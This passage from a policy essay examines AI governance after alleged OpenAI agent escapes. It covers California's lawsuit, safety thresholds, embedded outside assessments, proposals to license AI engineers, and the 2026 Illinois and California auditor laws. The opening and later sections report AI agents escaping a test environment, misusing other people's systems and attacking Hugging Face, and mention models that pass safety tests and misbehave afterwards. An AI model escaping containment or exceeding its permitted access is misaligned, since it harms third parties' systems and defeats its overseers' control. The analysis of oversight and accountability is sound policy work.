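The loss-of-control incidents are a better place to look. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. If staff recorded earlier escapes as harmless and kept using the same test environment, they did what NASA's engineers did with eroded O-rings. To establish that, an investigator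 would need the date of each incident and the company's response. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it detailed information about the incidents.

California's theory of the case differs from that of Barkett and colleagues. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth before safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Normalization doesn't require anyone to know of the danger, because the people involved sincerely believe they are being careful. The distinction affects the remedy, since a fine may deter executives who knowingly took a risk but would do less to change the behavior of staff who no longer recognized an escape as a warning.

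No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. It also objected that the suit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but as a defence of safety it supports Barkett and colleagues' argument that common practice becomes the standard where no mature standard exists.

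### The case that written thresholds work

The companies can reply that their critics overlook the times the system worked as intended. OpenAI had defined a Critical cybersecurity model in writing more than a year before it had one. When it could not rule out that Astra met the definition, it stopped the work that fell short of stricter controls, and later gave the model's full hacking capabilities only to a small group of testers. Without the written threshold, executives might have spent those weeks arguing about whether the model was dangerous enough to justify a delay. Anthropic had also acted before any publicized disaster, releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected organizations because of the model's ability to find security flaws.

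Astra is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, but OpenAI gave up little, since it began to release the model less than four weeks after saying that it might be Critical. The framework also did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Most of its High requirements must be met before a company deploys a model, and the agents escaped during testing. According to California, OpenAI had deliberately left out of that testing protections that it builds into its public products.

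There is better evidence that safety reports work, at least as a source of information. Much of what outsiders know about the escape on 20 September comes from OpenAI, which discussed the incident again in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after the state sued. The company also conceded there that safety cases slow its releases. A company that only wanted to look safe would have had reasons to keep the incident quiet, although disclosure laws and the earlier scandal made silence riskier than usual.

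OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They will see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the staff responsible. This access could weaken two of the mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues describe, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

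Commentators disagree about why OpenAI started the assessment programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced the company to act, since OpenAI linked the assessments to an accord it had signed at the White House in September. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, replies that nobody was forcing the company to do anything, and the accord is indeed voluntary. OpenAI announced the programme on the day California sued, but it must have started negotiating with the four organizations well before that. It was probably responding to months of scrutiny, which put pressure on it but did not compel it to act.

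The assessors' powers are limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi argues that the programme falls short. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

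## Proposals to license AI engineers and accredit auditors

Neither the engineers who build OpenAI's models nor the assessors it has let into the company to examine them need a credential. Some scholars and lawmakers want to change that. Their proposals to license models, license engineers and accredit auditors are easy to confuse, but nuclear power keeps the equivalent jobs separate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor and, separately, the people who operate it, while inspectors from the industry's own institute check how the staff run the plant.

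A licence for a model is permission to train or release one particular system. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and compare it with the American systems for approving drugs and aircraft, in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it. They expect American courts to accept such a scheme for AI. They think the constitutional right to free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They see larger obstacles in administrative law, because Congress would have to pass a new statute and an agency following the usual rulemaking process may be too slow for AI.

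Model licensing restrains a company whatever its staff believe, so it doesn't need a profession to carry the norm. Licensing engineers works through the people who build the models, who could lose their livelihood for building recklessly. An accredited auditor can report that a company broke a rule, but she doesn't build the model, so she can't refuse to build it.

### Sharma's proposal

The most detailed plan for licensing AI engineers comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. She made the case briefly in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and developed it at length in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Her first example is the rush to build AI tools for hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. Developers produced hundreds within months, and some went from design to use on patients in four weeks. A review of 62 models meant to diagnose the disease or predict its course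 found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames basic engineering errors and the decision to sell half-finished products to desperate hospitals.

Under Sharma's plan, nobody could build commercial AI products without a licence. Applicants would first take a degree at an accredited university, with courses in safety, security and ethics, which few AI degrees now require. They would then have to demonstrate their competence to a federal licensing board of engineers and members of the public. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Sharma thinks training a model must count, but leaves open whether testing one or compiling its data should. She would not require licences for academic research or open-source projects, arguing that a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

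The profession would write its own technical and ethical standards. Sharma wants these to be far more precise than today's codes of ethics, like the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on one edition of that manual, reviewing research, testing draft criteria on patients and inviting public comment. An AI rulebook that took as long, begun when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, would have come out in 2026, so the board would need a much faster way to revise its rules.

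Engineers who broke the standards could face fines, retraining, suspension or the loss of their licence. They could also be sued for malpractice. American courts have refused to hold programmers to a professional standard, largely because no licensing law or enforceable code binds them. Licensing would change that, and people harmed by a product could then sue the engineer even if they had never dealt with her. But courts would judge her by the customary practice of competent colleagues, which would protect a careful engineer from a jury's hindsight.

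Sharma uses the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, to decide who is responsible in a large team. One engineer had approved an unsafe change by telephone or in conversation and assumed that someone else would check it. The civil engineers' society held that whoever puts a seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, making the person who gives final approval to a product responsible for everything from the choice of data to the attempts to make the model misbehave before release.

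The right to refuse is the most important part of the plan for restraint. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Sharma argues that Meta likewise could not make its engineers publish the weights of highly capable models if the profession concluded that doing so was against the public interest. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, interviewed her for Fordham in October, after the summer's escapes. She said that a licensed engineer could object to an order on professional grounds without having to resign, and that a profession gives its members loyalty to something outside their employer. She added that this was "not a quick fix", because professions develop when the people doing the work can meet freely, share information and gain knowledge and skills.

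In response to economists who regard licensing as a way to keep out competitors, Sharma argues that it makes sense where clients can't judge the quality of the work. This argument fits the evidence on midwives better than the evidence on dentists. She accepts that some licences are hard to defend. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. To stop the profession from protecting its own members, she would fund the licensing board generously, publish its proceedings and perhaps let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards.

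Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, also called for the AI industry to professionalize, at a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports that Logan cited the attack on Hugging Face and compared AI developers with doctors, who train for years because bad medical judgement can ruin lives. In a survey, four in five BCS members had said they wanted recognized training or certification in ethics.

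Logan emphasized assurance most, the work of checking AI systems for buyers, governments and the public. BCS leads a consortium that is helping the British government begin to build an assurance profession. Abbott's theory that professions compete for work is a reason for some caution here, because BCS would gain members and influence if employers began to demand professional credentials. Another reason is that the people BCS surveyed had already chosen to join a professional body.

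### How American engineers came to need licences, and mostly don't

The history of engineering is less encouraging than Sharma suggests when she lists "every other form of engineering, from civil to electrical" among the fields that have used her playbook.

Wyoming passed the first state law licensing engineers in 1907, after its state engineer found that untrained people were signing maps in water-rights applications. Other states followed, sometimes after a disaster. In 1937 a gas explosion at a school in New London, Texas, killed about 300 people, most of them children, and Texas began licensing engineers the same year. By about 1950 every state licensed them. Candidates today typically need to earn an accredited degree, complete about four years of supervised work and pass two exams. Once licensed, they can put their seal on plans, which makes them personally responsible for those plans.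 After the Hyatt Regency collapse, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers.

By common estimates, about four in five American engineers have no licence. Nearly all states have some form of industrial exemption, which lets a company's employees design its products without a licence as long as they don't offer engineering services directly to the public. An engineer who would need a licence to design a footbridge for a town can therefore generally design part of an airliner without one. Defenders of the exemption point out that manufacturers are liable for their products and that regulators certify aircraft.

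An engineer at a frontier developer is in much the same position as the aircraft designer. If a legislature simply added AI to the existing list of engineering disciplines, the exemption would cover almost everyone who trains a frontier model. Sharma's plan would need a statute without that exemption, which manufacturers have successfully defended for decades.

The attempt to license programmers ran into the same problem. People have debated the idea for decades, as the security expert Bruce Schneier notes in *Licensing AI Engineers*. Texas recognized software engineering as a licensed discipline in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose code of ethics made little difference to programmers' choices in the 2018 experiment, had been working with another computing society to define what a software engineer should know. In 1999 its council declared licensing premature, and in 2000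 the association withdrew from the joint effort. It argued that nobody yet knew which knowledge made software safe, so a licence would falsely assure the public that its holder was competent.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the licensing examinations, began offering one in software engineering in 2013. By 2018 it had given the examination five times, to 81 candidates in all. It dropped the examination after a last sitting in April 2019.

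Few programmers had any reason to take the exam, since their employers didn't require a licence. The failure is therefore good evidence that an optional licence will not create a profession, but weak evidence about a compulsory one, which programmers would have to sit the exam to get, whether or not it made software safer. The computing association's objection is more serious for AI. Engineers can calculate the load that a walkway will bear, but nobody has yet found a similarly reliable way to predict how a model will behave, so an examiner can't test candidates on it. OpenAI itself has warned that a model may pass its safety tests and still misbehave afterwards.

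### A duty beyond the employer

A licence can restrain engineers only if it gives them a duty that outweighs their duty to the company. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt doubted that AI had the foundations for such a duty. He compared AI development with medicine because companies and governments had borrowed many of their AI principles from medical ethics, and he found four things that medicine has and AI lacks.

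Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and the law requires them to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users. Medicine also has a long history of codes and cases that show doctors what good conduct means in practice. Ethics committees, professional review and similar methods help turn principles into decisions, and licensing boards and courts can hold doctors to account.

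Accountancy is one answer to the point about shared aims. A company pays the accountant who audits its books, but investors she has never met rely on her opinion, and American courts came to hold that she owes some of them a duty too. Sharma uses this history to argue that the law can create a duty where the employment relationship doesn't. That can take a long time. In Sharma's account, the profession reformed its standards after one financial crisis and had to do so again after the next.

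Medicine's history and methods set it apart from AI engineering less than they seem to, because medicine once lacked them too. Sharma cites an estimate that perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write in the mid-nineteenth century, and surgeons reused dropped instruments without sterilizing them. She concludes that a field can build its standards while it professionalizes. Elizabeth Seger replied differently in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She conceded that broad principles give engineers little practical guidance, but argued that they can still influence a field's culture, which in time changes what its members think worth doing.

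Mittelstadt thought it odd that societies license doctors but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them, and he suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems first. He objected to principles that lacked the support of accountability, legal duty and tested methods. A licence would supply most of the accountability and part of the legal duty, but researchers would still have to discover the methods.

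That gap is a problem for the malpractice standard. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whom Sharma discusses, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard while experts agree on so little. Sharma answers that this disagreement is the reason to professionalize. But if courts defer to customary practice and every developer tests dangerous agents in leaky environments, an engineer who does the same has a defence. This is close to the drift that Barkett and colleagues fear. To prevent it, the profession would have to write strict rules before courts began to rely on customary practice.

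### Whether the duty would include holding back

A duty to the public does not necessarily require engineers to stop work on a system. Most of the errors that Sharma wants to prevent are failures of workmanship, such as using biased data or selling a tool before anyone has tested it properly. A rule against them requires engineers to build the system well. She also argues that engineers should sometimes refuse to build a system, such as software that supposedly judges job applicants' personalities. The medical profession adopted a rule of that kind when it banned doctors from taking part in executions, though states still found doctors willing to help.

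Engineers would have to agree on what work to refuse, and they currently don't. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey were evenly split between favoring slower and faster progress. If such people wrote their profession's standards by consensus, they might require careful testing but would be unlikely to forbid a training run. Many of them also believe that AI will cure diseases, as Sharma acknowledged in October. An engineer who believes this could feel that her oath obliged her to work faster, much as the weapons physicists at Livermore felt that they were preventing a war.

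Sharma's proposal leaves a further gap because it would license the building of commercial products but exempt research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test inside OpenAI, before anyone had sold them to the public. A company that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers might not need any licensed engineers. The exemption also weakens the threat of discipline, because an engineer who lost her licence could move to an unlicensed research post at the same company. A licence meant to restrain frontier development would have to cover large training runs, whatever the model's purpose.

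### Whether engineers could act on it

Professional codes have given employees who refuse orders less protection than Sharma hopes for. Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, objected in 1975 to developing a medicine containing a lot of saccharin, which many then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued, citing the Hippocratic oath. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), New Jersey's supreme court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal. But it ruled against her, partly because the oath did not clearly forbid the research and the company had not yet begun to test the medicine on people.

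Pierce had the licence and the oath that Sharma wants for AI engineers, and lost because the oath was vague. Her case fits the experiment with 21 oaths, where the most effective wording named the exact act. "Do no harm" would give an engineer little protection. She would have a far better case under a rule such as "do not start a run above this size until an outside team has tested the isolation", and her employer would know in advance what she could not do.

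If one engineer refused to approve a training run, the employer might still find another who would. Suppose the law required one licensed engineer to approve each frontier training run, as Sharma's idea of a seal implies. If a company employs 200 licensed engineers and 2 per cent of them would approve a reckless run, it has four to choose from. The rule's effectiveness would then depend on how the licensing board treated the engineer who signed, and professional bodies have seldom punished members for doing what a powerful employer wanted. A rule that everyone working on the run had to obey would be harder to evade, until the company automated most of their work.

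A licence could still help a dissenter who has colleagues on her side. At present an engineer who objects is giving a personal opinion, but if she could cite a rule that binds everyone on her team, the manager would have to justify going ahead. Sharma adds that a portable credential would make it easier for her to leave and start a rival firm, though her old employer would lose a cautious engineer.

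### How many developers a licence would reach

Sharma told Gosier that the United States will not slow down unless its competitors agree to do the same, since Chinese developers are producing comparably powerful models. A federal licence would bind engineers in California but not those in Hangzhou. American companies could also avoid it in part by moving some of the work to offices abroad.

Model licences do better on this point than engineer licences, because a government can refuse to admit a foreign product that has not passed its tests, wherever its makers live, as it does with drugs. Neither kind of licence reaches a system that a foreign developer uses in its own country or whose weights anyone can download.

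There are few frontier developers, however, and several of the leading ones are American, so a licence in one country would cover a much larger share of this field than of dentistry. Norms can also spread without treaties, through the normative isomorphism that has given doctors in most countries similar rules. But this took generations in medicine, and it works best when foreign colleagues want to join the same profession, whereas American and Chinese developers have reasons to see each other primarily as rivals.

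### The auditor laws of 2026

No American state has adopted Sharma's plan, but Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that could create an occupation of AI auditors. Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September, according to CIO Dive.

| Law | What it requires | From when | Who pays the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result |
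| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must register and stay independent | 1 January 2029 | Not specified; the auditor may accept reasonable pay for the audit |
| California SB 813 | The state must write criteria for designating expert "independent verification organizations" | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result |

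Illinois is the only state that requires developers of frontier AI to hire an independent auditor; the comparable laws in California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer must also publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

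Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Crowell & Moring write that auditors will examine a model's risks and the measures against them. But DLA Piper (2026), quoting the act, writes that they will check compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. On that reading, an auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its promises. She could report a developer that ignored a pledge to pause, but not one that had openly withdrawn the pledge the year before, as Anthropic did.

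The law also helps employees who see a problem before the auditor does. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous channel for concerns, give monthly updates to anyone who reports one, and brief their directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine considers this stronger than California's protection. The channel gives engineers part of what Sharma wants from a licence, a way to object without resigning, though it doesn't entitle them to stop work they report as dangerous.

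California's AB 1405 does more to define the occupation. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit from 2029 without registering. Registration therefore resembles a licence, but the state will not test auditors' competence. Auditors submit their contact details, any certificates they hold, the standards they apply and a description of their services in no more than 500 words. The state must add a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The act requires no degree, examination or period of supervised work, so it would not teach newcomers any norms.

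The conduct rules are stricter than the entry rules. An auditor may not check her own work, have a financial interest in the company beyond her fee, or seek a job there during the audit. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held a responsible post at the company in the work being audited. Each audit team must have the skills the audit needs, and its report must list anything the auditor was unable to assess. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving her a chance to correct the problem.

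An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that provision, so an auditor can now begin negotiating the day after she finishes. Frontier developers often want to hire the people best able to audit them, and an auditor who hopes for a job with the company may soften her findings. Legislators may have feared that a longer ban would leave too few qualified auditors.

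SB 813 creates a higher tier of designated experts, but no company has to use one. The version before the California Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer, civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Certifiers might then have competed for business by being lenient. The final act, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), only allows a court to take an audit into account. It also requires the state to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies. These groups are close to the meeting place that Sharma thinks a profession has to start with.

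Business groups opposed the register with an argument the computing association had used against licences in 1999. According to a summary of a hearing by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. A supporter of the bill said at the hearing that businesses could not work without audited accounts. The Chamber was right about the standards, and under the act, auditors are to follow recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But auditors may develop standards faster once somebody has to hire them, and Illinois has made such hiring mandatory.

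### Who pays, and whose norms

All the laws allow the audited company to pay its auditor, and Illinois also requires the company to choose the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, notes that payment cannot depend on the audit's results. That rule does not stop a company from hiring a different auditor the next year because it disliked the results.

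An auditor could lose a lot of money by writing a harsh report about a developer that pays her. Suppose she earns a profit of $1 million a year from the developer, which normally renews her contract with a probability of 90 per cent. She can then expect about nine more audits. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50 per cent, she can expect only five, so the report costs her about $4 million. She can't easily replace the client, because there are only a handful of large frontier developers.

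An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such pressure matters and that governments can reduce it. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging an AI company's safeguards. Still, Illinois could adopt the same arrangement without waiting for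 a science of AI safety to develop.

The laws may also influence which occupation gets the auditing work. In California, licensed accountants can satisfy most of the rules on reporting and independence by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants thus enter the market with a code, a disciplinary body and long experience of auditing. Organizations such as METR and Apollo Research know far more about testing models but do not belong to a comparable profession.

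Abbott would expect accountants and safety researchers to compete, and they would bring different norms. Accountants learn to compare a company's records with its obligations and insist on documents. Safety researchers try to make a model do what its developer says it won't. Accountants working alone might confirm that a developer had filled in every form before a dangerous release. Safety researchers working alone might find a serious flaw but miss that managers had known about it for months. California requires each audit team to have the necessary skills among its members, so firms may employ both. Senior staff at those firms will then decide what junior auditors learn to regard as a finding.
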